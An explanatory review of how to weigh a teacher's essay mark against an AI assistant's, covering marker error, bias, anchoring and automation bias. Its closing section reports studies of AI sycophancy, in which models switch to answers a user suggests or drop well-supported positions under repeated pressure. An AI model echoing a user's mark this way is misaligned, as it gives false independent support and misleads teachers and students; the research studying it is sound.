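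When two marks for one essay conflict, it helps to know how large a marker's errors typically are. If two equally good markers correlate at $r$, the standard deviation of each one's errors is the standard deviation of the marks multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. If the marks have a standard deviation of 9.4, which is ordinary for UK psychology, a correlation of 0.72 implies a typical error of 5 marks. The correlations at the low and high ends of Dracup's range imply typical errors of 6.8 and 2.5 marks.

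### Severity, order and names

Part of a teacher's error is systematic, because some people mark harshly and others generously. Lunz, Stahl and Wright, quoted by Meadows and Billington, wrote that judges cannot be "trained, cajoled or coerced" into equal severity. A constant bias would be easy to correct for once known, and Lunz and O'Neil found judges whose severity stayed much the same for ten years. But when Congdon and McQueen followed 16 examiners of writing for a week, ten were significantly harsher or more lenient on the last day than on the first, so a correction based on one week's marking can be wrong the next.

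Testing organisations try to control drift with calibration sets, which are essays that raters must score accurately before they start. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019), 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays each, and the benefit of one calibration lasted at least three days. A teacher marking alone usually has no such check.

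The order in which essays are marked matters too. Hales and Tokar found that student teachers gave two average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Hughes and colleagues warned markers about this contrast effect, and in a later experiment gave them model essays to refer to, but neither measure eliminated it.

Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, found that work graded later at a large American university received lower scores and less polite comments. Canvas, the university's learning platform, sorts submissions by surname, so the same students tend to come last. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet were disadvantaged instead, which is good evidence that grading order was responsible. Work graded later also drew more complaints, which Pei and colleagues take as a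 sign of worse grading, although students might complain more about low marks even if the marks were accurate. According to the Hechinger Report, students with surnames from U to Z lose about 0.6 points out of 100.

Knowing who wrote the work has a larger effect, at least in experiments. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 20 studies in which 1,935 graders learned something irrelevant about a student, such as ethnicity, appearance or poor earlier work. The information shifted marks by 0.36 standard deviations on average. That is 1.8 marks if different graders' marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 5.

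Evidence of this bias is less clear outside experiments. Marking without names should remove it, but Meadows and Billington found that doing so closed a gap between men and women in some studies and made no difference in others. Lee and Newton (2021), in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, reviewed 22 comparisons of teachers' assessments with test results. They found mixed evidence on ethnicity, often a slight leaning towards girls, and more consistent signs of bias against disadvantaged pupils and those with special educational needs. They warn that a divergence does not prove that teachers are biased, since the test may itself be biased or may measure something different.

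In *Systematic gaps in teacher judgement*, Cassagneau-Francis, Macmillan and colleagues (2025) studied teachers' grading without comparing it with test scores. When the pandemic cancelled England's A levels in 2020, teachers graded their students and ranked them within each grade. The researchers compared the lowest-ranked student in one grade with the highest-ranked student in the grade below, who should be nearly equal. After allowing for exam results at 16, the student with the higher grade was 2.3 percentage points more likely to be female and 1.2 points more likely to be white. Results at 16 are an imperfect guide to ability at 18, so some of these gaps may reflect real differences in ability.

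None of these biases is big enough to explain a gap of 11 marks by itself. They matter because they repeatedly affect the same students, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

### What a teacher may know and an assistant may not

A teacher also has information that should affect the mark. Suppose the essay question has two halves, and the assistant gave 61 partly because it found no answer to the second. If the teacher told the class in a lecture to leave that half out, the assistant has marked the essay against a task the students weren't set. Knowing what was taught can raise the mark, if the student omitted a theory because the course never reached it, or lower it, if the student took an impressive argument straight from a handout.

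A teacher's mark may also include an agreed adjustment, for instance because the student was ill during an exam. Ofqual's *Special consideration in GCSE, AS and A level* reports 725,115 requests in summer 2025, of which the boards approved 96.1%, mostly as changes to marks. An adjustment compensates for circumstances and doesn't reflect the quality of the writing, so the assistant should leave it out of the comparison. If the teacher's 72 includes an agreed 3 marks for illness, the assistant should compare its 61 with 69.

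Sympathy can look much like this kind of knowledge. A teacher who knows that a student worked hard through a bereavement may add 3 marks without any agreement, while a classmate who never mentioned a similar loss gets no extra marks. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the teacher could write the reason down and apply it to everyone in the same position. "She deserves a First" fails this test, but "I told the class to answer only the first half" passes, and the assistant can mark the essay again with that instruction.

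A harder case is information that predicts quality but still has no place in the mark. A student who has earned five Firsts will probably write another good essay, so a statistician trying to predict its quality would use the earlier marks. But a marker who used them would be giving the student credit for last year's essays. Whether earlier work should count depends on what the assessment is meant to measure. It isn't proper evidence of the quality of one essay, but it was proper evidence in the national curriculum assessments that Lee and Newton discuss, because teachers were judging attainment over a whole programme of study.

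Expertise and prejudice can also be hard to separate. Husbands (1976), also in the review by Meadows and Billington, had 11 examiners mark 15 social science essays and found that some examiners were influenced by their own ideological position. Husbands thought some of these disagreements about what makes a good answer might be legitimate. An assistant cannot settle that kind of dispute by producing a mark.

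### Combining the two marks

Once the teacher has supplied the relevant facts and removed any adjustment, both marks can go into one estimate of $T$, the mark the essay deserves. Before anyone reads the essay, we know only that deserved marks in this group have mean $m$ and variance $t^2$. The teacher's mark is $H = T + \text{error}$, where the error has variance $h^2$. The machine mark is $M = a + bT + \text{error}$, where the error has variance $s^2$. A value of $b$ below 1 represents compression.

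If all three distributions are normal and the two errors are unrelated, the most probable $T$ is the one that makes this sum smallest:

$$\frac{(T-m)^2}{t^2} + \frac{(H-T)^2}{h^2} + \frac{(M-a-bT)^2}{s^2}$$

The three terms penalise a value of $T$ for being far from the group average, far from the teacher's mark, and far from what the machine mark suggests. Differentiating with respect to $T$ and setting the result to zero gives

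$$\frac{T-m}{t^2} - \frac{H-T}{h^2} - \frac{b(M-a-bT)}{s^2} = 0$$

and collecting the terms in $T$ gives the best estimate:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{m/t^2 + H/h^2 + b(M-a)/s^2}{1/t^2 + 1/h^2 + b^2/s^2}$$

For the essay with marks of 72 and 61, assume that $m = 63.5$, $t = 8$, $h = 5$, $a = 38.7$, $b = 0.35$ and $s = 5$. These values are illustrative but realistic. In the data from Corsi and colleagues, the average human mark was 63.5 and the average machine mark was 60.9. The assumed machine reproduces that machine average and the flattest of the three slopes they measured, 0.25. $b$ is higher than 0.25 because random error in human marks makes the measured slope shallower. The assumptions also imply a correlation of 0.72 between two teachers' marks and 0.41 between a teacher's marks and the machine's.

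From the teacher's mark alone, the estimate is

$$\frac{63.5/64 + 72/25}{1/64 + 1/25} = 69.6$$

With the machine mark included, it is

$$\frac{63.5/64 + 72/25 + 0.35 \times 22.3/25}{1/64 + 1/25 + 0.1225/25} = 69.1$$

A gap of 11 marks has moved the estimate by half a mark. To see why, we can convert the machine mark to the teacher's scale by undoing the compression: $(61 - 38.7)/0.35 = 63.7$. This also magnifies the machine's error, from 5 marks to $5/0.35 = 14.3$. The estimate is then an average of three numbers, each weighted by one over its squared error.

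| Source | Mark on the teacher's scale | Typical error | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 63.5 | 8 | 26% |
| Teacher's mark | 72 | 5 | 66% |
| Machine mark, converted | 63.7 | 14.3 | 8% |

The AI's mark gets less weight than how well the group usually does. On these assumptions, there is a 74% chance that the deserved mark is closer to 72 than to 61.

The teacher's accuracy matters much more than the machine's mark. If two teachers' marks correlated at 0.47, with the same overall spread, the estimate based on the teacher's 72 alone would be only 67.5. At a correlation of 0.93, it would be 71.4. Learning that this teacher is 3 marks too generous would lower the estimate by about 2 marks, four times as much as the machine's 61 does.

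The estimate is useful for deciding which mark to doubt, but nobody should award it as the student's mark. Part of the drop from 72 to 69.6 comes from the group average. This adjustment is statistically sound because a high mark is more likely to be too high than too low, but a student should not lose a First because classmates wrote weaker essays. The objection is stronger if an assistant replaces $m$ with the average for the student's school or ethnic group.

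### Large gaps and unexpected gaps

A machine that compresses its marks into a narrow range usually marks strong work low, so a low mark for strong work adds little information. If the teacher gives 72, we would expect a machine mark of about 63 under the assumptions above, and the actual mark of 61 is only 2 below that. The estimate moves by 0.23 of a mark for each mark of difference between the machine's actual and expected marks, and does not use the raw gap between the teacher's mark and the machine's.

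| Teacher | Machine | Expected machine mark | Estimate from teacher alone | Estimate with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 61 | 63.1 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
| 72 | 72 | 63.1 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| 52 | 64 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 56.6 |

In the second row the two marks are the same, and the machine mark has four times the effect it had when they were 11 apart. The machine hardly ever gives a 72, so this one is real support for the First.

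In the third row the teacher gives 52 and the machine 64. The gap is 12 marks, only one more than in the first case, but compression accounts for only 6 of them. The machine's 64 is above its average and converts to 72 on the teacher's scale. The estimate rises by 1.4 marks, nearly three times as much as in the first case. The teacher's mark is still probably the closer of the two, with a probability of 63%, but there is more reason to look again.

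Rules written for two human markers don't make this distinction. *How is my work marked?*, a University of York undergraduate handbook page, treats a difference on a literature survey as significant if it is at least 10% and crosses a class boundary, or if the marks fall on either side of the pass mark. This rule makes sense for two people using the same scale. Applied to this machine, it would find a significant discrepancy on 42% of all essays with a teacher's mark of 72, even if the teacher had marked every one as well as usual.

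### Unread pages and wrong additions

The formula assumes that the teacher's errors are all differences in judgement, which are usually a few marks and rarely more than ten. But a teacher can also make a slip, such as missing the last two pages of a scanned essay or adding four criterion marks wrongly, and the resulting error can be any size.

The machine mark by itself is a poor way to detect a teacher's slips. Suppose one in a hundred of the teacher's marks contains a slip, which raises the typical error from 5 marks to 15. When the teacher gives 52 and this machine gives 64, the probability of a slip rises only from 1% to about 1.3%, because the machine is too imprecise for a 12-mark gap to be strong evidence.

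But an assistant can give evidence as well as a mark. If the teacher's comments say that the essay never considers opposing evidence, and the assistant points to a page that does, the teacher can read that page. If the criterion marks are 10, 18, 17 and 17 and the recorded total is 72, anyone can check that they add up to 62. Evidence like this can settle the matter however bad the assistant is at marking, because the teacher doesn't have to trust its judgement. A teacher who finds an unread page should also stop giving the 52 any weight, because it was a mark for the essay without that page.

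Slips appear to be a small share of the errors in public exams. Ofqual reports that schools challenged 1,145 GCSE grades in 2025 through reviews that look only for administrative errors, and that 80 of those grades changed. The total number of grades changed because of slips must be higher, because ordinary reviews of marking include the same check. A teacher without an exam board's procedures might well make more slips.

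### Better machines, shared errors and class boundaries

The 8% weight applies to one hypothetical machine, and a better one should get much more. A machine with no compression and errors the same size as the teacher's would get the same weight as the teacher. The GCSE results of Fox and colleagues suggest that some models now do better than that on some tasks. The table shows what happens to the 72 and the 61 as the machine improves, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ in the last three rows.

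| Machine | Estimate | Chance that 72 is closer than 61 | Chance that the essay deserves 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed, as above | 69.1 | 74% | 42% |
| As accurate as the teacher | 66.0 | 44% | 11% |
| As accurate as the teacher, errors correlated at 0.5 | 65.8 | 43% | 14% |
| More accurate (typical error of 3) | 63.9 | 14% | Under 1% |

The same pair of marks can therefore favour the teacher or strongly favour the assistant. If the assistant doesn't know which row applies to it, it can't tell how much weight its 61 deserves. When the two markers are equally accurate, the 61 is slightly more likely to be right because it is nearer the group average.

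Shared errors make little difference to the estimate in the third row, though they make it less certain. But they can make the compressed machine's mark useless. If its errors correlated with the teacher's at 0.35, the estimate would stay at 69.6 whatever mark the machine gave. A high machine mark would suggest a better essay, but it would also suggest that something had made both markers generous, and the two effects would cancel.

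Nobody has measured this correlation directly, but there is reason to suspect it is above zero. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, human and machine marks both rose with length. Meadows and Billington describe an older study in which A level examiners gave higher marks to longer English literature answers with more quotations. Longer answers may be better, but if some are only longer, a teacher and a machine could both overrate them, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the mark.

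Near a class boundary, a change in the estimate can alter the class even when it is much smaller than the estimate's error. The 69.6 rounds to a First and the 69.1 does not, but the typical error is about 4 marks either way, and the compressed machine lowers the chance that the essay deserves a First only from 46% to 42%. Even with an excellent reliability of 0.95, tests of 14-year-olds in England would put 24% of pupils at the wrong level, according to a calculation by Wiliam that Meadows and Billington report. A disagreement matters more near a boundary, which may justify a second look, but the machine mark is no more accurate there.

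## How the machine's mark sways the teacher

The calculation that weighed a teacher's 72 against a machine's 61 assumed that the teacher had marked the essay without seeing the 61. Seeing the 61 first pulls the teacher's own mark towards it. This effect, called anchoring, occurs even if the 61 came from a colleague. Automation bias adds to the pull, because the teacher checks the 61 less carefully when a machine produced it. Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. It leads a teacher to discount the 61 because it came from a machine, even if the same mark from a colleague would have been persuasive.

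To separate these effects, an experimenter would need three groups of teachers marking the same essay. One group would see no suggested mark, a second would see a 61 from a colleague, and a third would see a 61 from an AI. Comparing the first two groups would show how much a suggested mark sways teachers when no AI is involved. Comparing the last two would show what the AI label adds or removes. This design would measure only the label's average effect, which could be zero if half the teachers trust a machine more than a colleague and the other half trust it less.

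### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure the pull of advice by the share of the distance that a person moves towards it, which they call the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{initial judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial judgement}}$$

If a teacher would have given 72, sees the machine's 61 and settles on 66, the weight is (66 − 72)/(61 − 72), or 0.55. The weight is 0 if the teacher ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it and negative if they move away from it. The formula is difficult to apply to marking because it needs an initial judgement, and a teacher who sees the machine's mark before reading the essay never forms one.

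*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) collects several published measures of how far people move towards advice. Soll and Larrick found in 2009 that people typically move about 30% of the way. Logg and colleagues found about 45% for advice from algorithms, and Pálfi and colleagues found 54% among general practitioners who saw an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show that people follow machines more than they follow one another. People do seem to normally move part of the way. In an experiment on pension investments, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but kept considerable weight on their first judgement.

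Whether a weight is too high depends on the adviser. A weight of 0.5 is about right for independent advice from someone as accurate as the teacher. The compressed machine in the earlier calculation should get far less. If we leave out the group average, which should not affect a student's mark, the machine's 61 justifies lowering the teacher's 72 by only 0.9 of a mark.

| Weight of advice | Basis | The 72 becomes |
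|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | What the compressed machine deserves | 71.1 |
| 0.30 | Typical in experiments on advice | 68.7 |
| 0.45 | Advice from algorithms | 67.1 |
| 0.50 | What an equally accurate marker deserves | 66.5 |
| 0.54 | General practitioners with an AI | 66.1 |

If a teacher gave the machine's mark the ordinary weight of 0.30, this student would lose a First, although the evidence justified a change of less than one mark. That would be over-reliance on this assistant, but the same weight would be under-reliance on an assistant as accurate as the teacher.

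Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment resembles marking in that experts gave a number from 0 to 100 by eye. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the participants estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the second set of estimates, a person's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. For half the images the participants had a ten-second countdown, and the weights for those were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

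The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%) moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side when the AI's figure was wrong. Another 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side when the AI's figure was correct.

These numbers probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group made the second set of estimates without the AI. People who ignored the AI would still have given slightly different figures the second time, and some of those changes would have crossed the threshold. Their second estimates would also tend to agree with the AI's, because both track the true percentage.

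### The same wrong mark from a colleague and from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) is the largest experiment on how teachers respond to an AI's mark. The participants were 1,339 teachers from ordinary day schools across Greece. Each saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise labelled each of its five answer elements as correct or incorrect. In one version four elements were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. In the other only one was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI grading system had. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark.

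| Suggested mark of 5 | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left about 0.30 points (22%) more of the error in place if it was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a colleague's. This estimate adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. Teachers were randomly assigned a label, so the label itself is the likely cause of the difference.

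When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the 0.30 found for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that an analysis of both versions together found a significant difference between them. But the study's public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), gives a planned sample of 600 participants and mentions only the comparison between a human and an AI grader, not harsh and lenient errors. The difference between the harsh and lenient versions therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

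The errors under the colleague's label are more striking than the difference between the labels. These teachers only had to count the correct elements and double the number, yet when the suggested mark was harsh, their marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair one. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to strong anchoring on the 5. They may be right, but every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so we can't tell what they would have given without one.

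That missing group matters because the weight teachers gave the suggestion depends on the mark they would have given on their own. Suppose nearly all the errors were on the low side, so that the average mark for the better work was about 6.6. If teachers would have given it 8, they moved 1.4 of the 3 points towards the suggestion, a weight of advice of 0.46. If they would have given it 7, perhaps because they thought the one wrong element was the most important, they moved 0.4 of 2 points, a weight of only 0.19. The experiment fits either figure, but it does measure the effect of the label, which moved teachers a further 0.30 of the 3 points, or a tenth of the way, towards the harsh mark. On the essay with marks of 72 and 61, a tenth of the gap would be about one mark.

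Goulas and colleagues report that teachers tended to mark upwards in both versions. This moves a mark closer to the correct 8 when the suggestion is too low, but further from the correct 2 when the suggestion is too high. The larger errors in the lenient version therefore don't show that teachers anchor more strongly on generous marks.

Two further trials include teachers who see no AI mark. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to divide 1,500 teachers equally between no suggestion, an AI's mark, and an AI's mark with a short rationale. Some of the suggested marks would be wrong. This trial could measure the full effect of seeing an AI's mark, but not how much of that effect comes from the AI label, because it has no colleague's mark for comparison.

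In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned a trial in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one real handwritten script. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant the researchers had built to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the name on the script to test whether an assistant reduces or increases bias. The registry entries, last updated in October 2025 and January 2026, contain no results.

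### Did teachers think the harsh AI was more competent?

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI label to what teachers thought of the grader. After marking, the teachers rated the grader's ability and four other qualities on a scale from −5 to 5. Megalokonomou summarised the explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it’s being strict, people read that as competence."

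The evidence for this is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The estimate here is $a \times b$, where $a$ is the change the AI label produces in the rating of the grader's ability, and $b$ is the change in the teacher's error that goes with a rating one point higher. For harsh marks, the product was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The paper concludes that teachers thought the AI was more able than a colleague and so left more of its error in place.

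But the same paper reports that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. On those ratings, $a$ is negative, so the product can be positive only if $b$ is negative too. A negative $b$ would contradict the explanation, because it would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able left less of the error in place. The smaller gap might help explain why the label had a worse effect on harsh marks than on lenient ones, but it cannot explain why teachers followed the AI more closely than a colleague they considered more able.

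Another difficulty is that teachers rated the grader after deciding whether to accept its mark. Silicon Canals, an online publication that examined the study, points out that they may have rated it highly to justify accepting the mark. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive rather than fully causal. These doubts don't affect the 0.30, which rests on random assignment, but they leave the reason for it unknown.

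For harsh marks, the label's effect was 0.46 among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and technology teachers, and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the intervals overlap and that readers should interpret the differences cautiously. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing reliably, so these results don't establish that the keenest users of AI check it least, though Monash Business School comes close to saying so in its account.

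What people say about AI is a poor guide to how they use its advice. The Greek teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.03 on the scale from −5 to 5), but the AI label made them correct harsh marks less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. Asking teachers how much they trust an assistant therefore can't tell an institution whether they over-rely on it.

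### Warnings that lower a mark

A machine can also sway a teacher without suggesting a mark. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper, of middling quality, with a report from an invented AI-detection system. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. For half the teachers, it also highlighted four formulaic sentences in red and was worded to match. The teachers then marked the paper out of 100.

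| Reported AI content | No highlighting | Red highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

Without highlighting, the higher percentage lowered the average mark by nearly 13 points, more than the 11-point gap between 72 and 61. With highlighting, it lowered the average by 20 points. Highlighting made little difference when the reported percentage was low.

Part of this drop may be defensible. A teacher who believes a chatbot wrote a paper has a reason to give less credit for original thinking. But ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7 without highlighting, even though the logic of an argument does not depend on who wrote it. The ratings for originality, language and structure were so closely related that Du and colleagues treat them as parts of one overall judgement, which suspicion about authorship seems to have lowered.

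Every group in the experiment received a report, and none heard the same suspicion from a colleague, so we can't separate the effect of distrusting the student from that of trusting the machine. The two percentages were also extreme, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detection tool. Still, a marking assistant that flags one problem, such as a doubtful reference, could lower a teacher's marks for unrelated criteria.

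### Why trust may not correct itself

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how far to trust an assistant by using it, as one might expect teachers to do. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all of the first four discussions, in half of them, or in none. The fifth discussion showed how much the chatbot influenced participants after that record.

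When participants learned the correct answer after every discussion, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two chatbots. Participants' reliance tended to be high at the beginning and fell only when they had evidence of errors.

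Essay marking is much closer to the condition without feedback, because a teacher who accepts an assistant's mark of 61 seldom finds out what several independent experts would have given. The comparison is imperfect because the participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates answering hard questions, of which a separate group of students had answered only 47% correctly. A teacher judging an essay in a familiar subject has more knowledge to rely on. But the result still undermines the hope that experience alone will teach people when to doubt an assistant.

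In another of the experiments, chatbots persuaded participants 83% of the time, and human advisers did so 65% of the time. The chatbots and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the chatbots may have argued better, and the gap can't be attributed to trust in machines alone. Goulas and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the suggested mark the same and changing only its label.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. Teachers are in a similar position if they can accept a mark of 61 with one click but must write a justification to change it.

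Teachers may check a more accurate assistant less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Teachers could therefore be least likely to catch the rare mistakes of a good assistant. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system gave no alert. If an assistant checks teachers' marks and flags only some of them, teachers may assume the unflagged marks are correct, although the assistant may have missed an error.

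### Rejecting good advice

Distrusting a machine can do as much damage as trusting it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the public's did. The cadets' training may be the reason, but they also differ from the public in other ways, and the researchers did not assign anyone to be trained.

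Most of the evidence that teachers distrust AI marks consists of their opinions. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 American teachers who tried an AI grading platform in their classes. The teachers valued its written comments as a quick first draft but distrusted its scores, with some reason. One reported that on a 10-point assessment, the tool had scored some students out of 10 and others out of 20. Other teachers found that it deducted points for things their mark schemes did not mention.

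Distrust of that kind is a reasonable response to visible errors. It becomes algorithm aversion when teachers reject marks that are right, or would have accepted the same marks from an equally unreliable colleague. The pilot had no reference marks and no comparison with a colleague, so it can't show either. Goulas and colleagues could have detected a net aversion to the AI's label, but for harsh marks they found the opposite. For lenient marks, the interval is too wide to rule out some aversion.

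### What a teacher's acceptance is worth

If a teacher accepts the assistant's 61, it is natural to count this as evidence that the 61 was right. How strong the evidence is depends on how often the teacher would have accepted a wrong mark. In a trial that the University of Michigan's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* describes, teaching assistants agreed with 88% of an AI's judgements against the mark scheme. Two invented cases show how differently such a figure can arise:

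| | Trusting teacher | Careful teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Machine marks that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Right marks that the teacher accepts | 95% | 96% |
| Wrong marks that the teacher accepts | 60% | 16% |
| All marks that the teacher accepts | 88% | 88% |
| Accepted marks that are right | 86% | 98% |

The trusting teacher's acceptance raises the chance that a mark is right only from 80% to 86%, while the careful teacher's raises it from 90% to 98%, removing most of the doubt. Both teachers accept marks at the same rate, so nobody can tell them apart without checking how they handle marks known to be wrong. In the Greek experiment, every suggested mark was wrong by three points and the correct answer was easy to work out, but the teachers left much of the error in place.

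Anchoring also hides part of the disagreement when a teacher changes the mark. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice, $w$, shows how much:

$$\text{final mark} - \text{machine mark} = (1 - w) \times (\text{teacher's initial mark} - \text{machine mark})$$

If the machine's mark is 61 and the teacher records 66, the visible gap is 5 marks. If the teacher gave the machine's mark a weight of 0.30, they would have given the essay about 68 alone. If the weight was 0.54, they would have given it about 72, which is a First. An institution that reviews only gaps of ten marks or more would miss this essay, even though an independent second marker might have been 11 marks away from the assistant. The assistant shouldn't treat the 66 as an independent mark that happens to be close to its own.

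Machine marks that are too low may need particular care, because labelling them as AI marks made teachers' corrections smaller. How often machines mark too low depends on the system. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave first-class work about 12 marks less than human markers did. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, models that saw no marked examples gave essays an average of 52.4 without a mark scheme and 53.6 with one, while human markers gave an average of 66.3. By contrast, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that AI marks for handwritten university exams were too generous by an average of 0.68 of a mark.

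An assistant that compresses its marks is most likely to mark the best essays too harshly. If it proposes 61 and the teacher accepts that or raises it only slightly, the essay could still deserve a First. Its generous errors on weak essays need checking too, because a teacher who accepts a 58 for work that deserves 48 may never discover that the student needed help. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw the AI label ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too lenient (1.81 points) than when it was too harsh (1.58), even though the label did not detectably increase the lenient error.

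## How the teacher's mark sways the machine

A teacher's mark can influence an assistant's in two ways. The assistant may see the teacher's mark, say 72, before it reads the essay, perhaps because the teacher mentions it when asking for a view. Or the assistant may mark the essay first and give it 61, and the teacher may then insist that 61 is wrong. Either way, the assistant may move towards 72 without finding anything new in the essay, so the teacher doesn't get an independent second opinion.

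An echo does harm because it looks the same as independent support. In the earlier calculation, a 72 from the compressed machine raised the estimate of the deserved mark from 69.6 to 71.7. If the machine gives 72 only because the teacher did, the estimate should stay at 69.6. A partial echo also misleads, because it hides part of the disagreement, as anchoring does when the teacher sees the machine's mark first.

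### Sycophancy over one turn and over ten

Researchers had measured the problem in an educational setting by 2025. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models. Each model answered every question five times, once with no hint and four times after a remark from an imaginary student, who either asked whether a particular answer was right or hesitated between two. For GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the whole range was about 8 points. When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to one the student had mentioned:

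| Model | Switched to an answer the student mentioned | Switched to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

A marking assistant that behaved like this would be most accurate when the teacher was already right and least accurate when the teacher needed correcting. But these models are several generations old, and each student made only one remark.

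A teacher who disagrees with an assistant may press the point over several messages. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) simulated such conversations, using a language model to play a user who sent five messages and adapted each to the assistant's last reply. In 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed in roughly half the scenarios or more. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a one-turn test would have missed nearly all of them.

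Those totals include flattery and exaggerated accusations. The most common fault was giving up a well-supported position under pressure alone, which happened in 33% of the conversations on average. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers built every scenario twice and preferred the version on which one of the models failed. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%, but it also made the models more likely to ignore or misrepresent what users said about their feelings.

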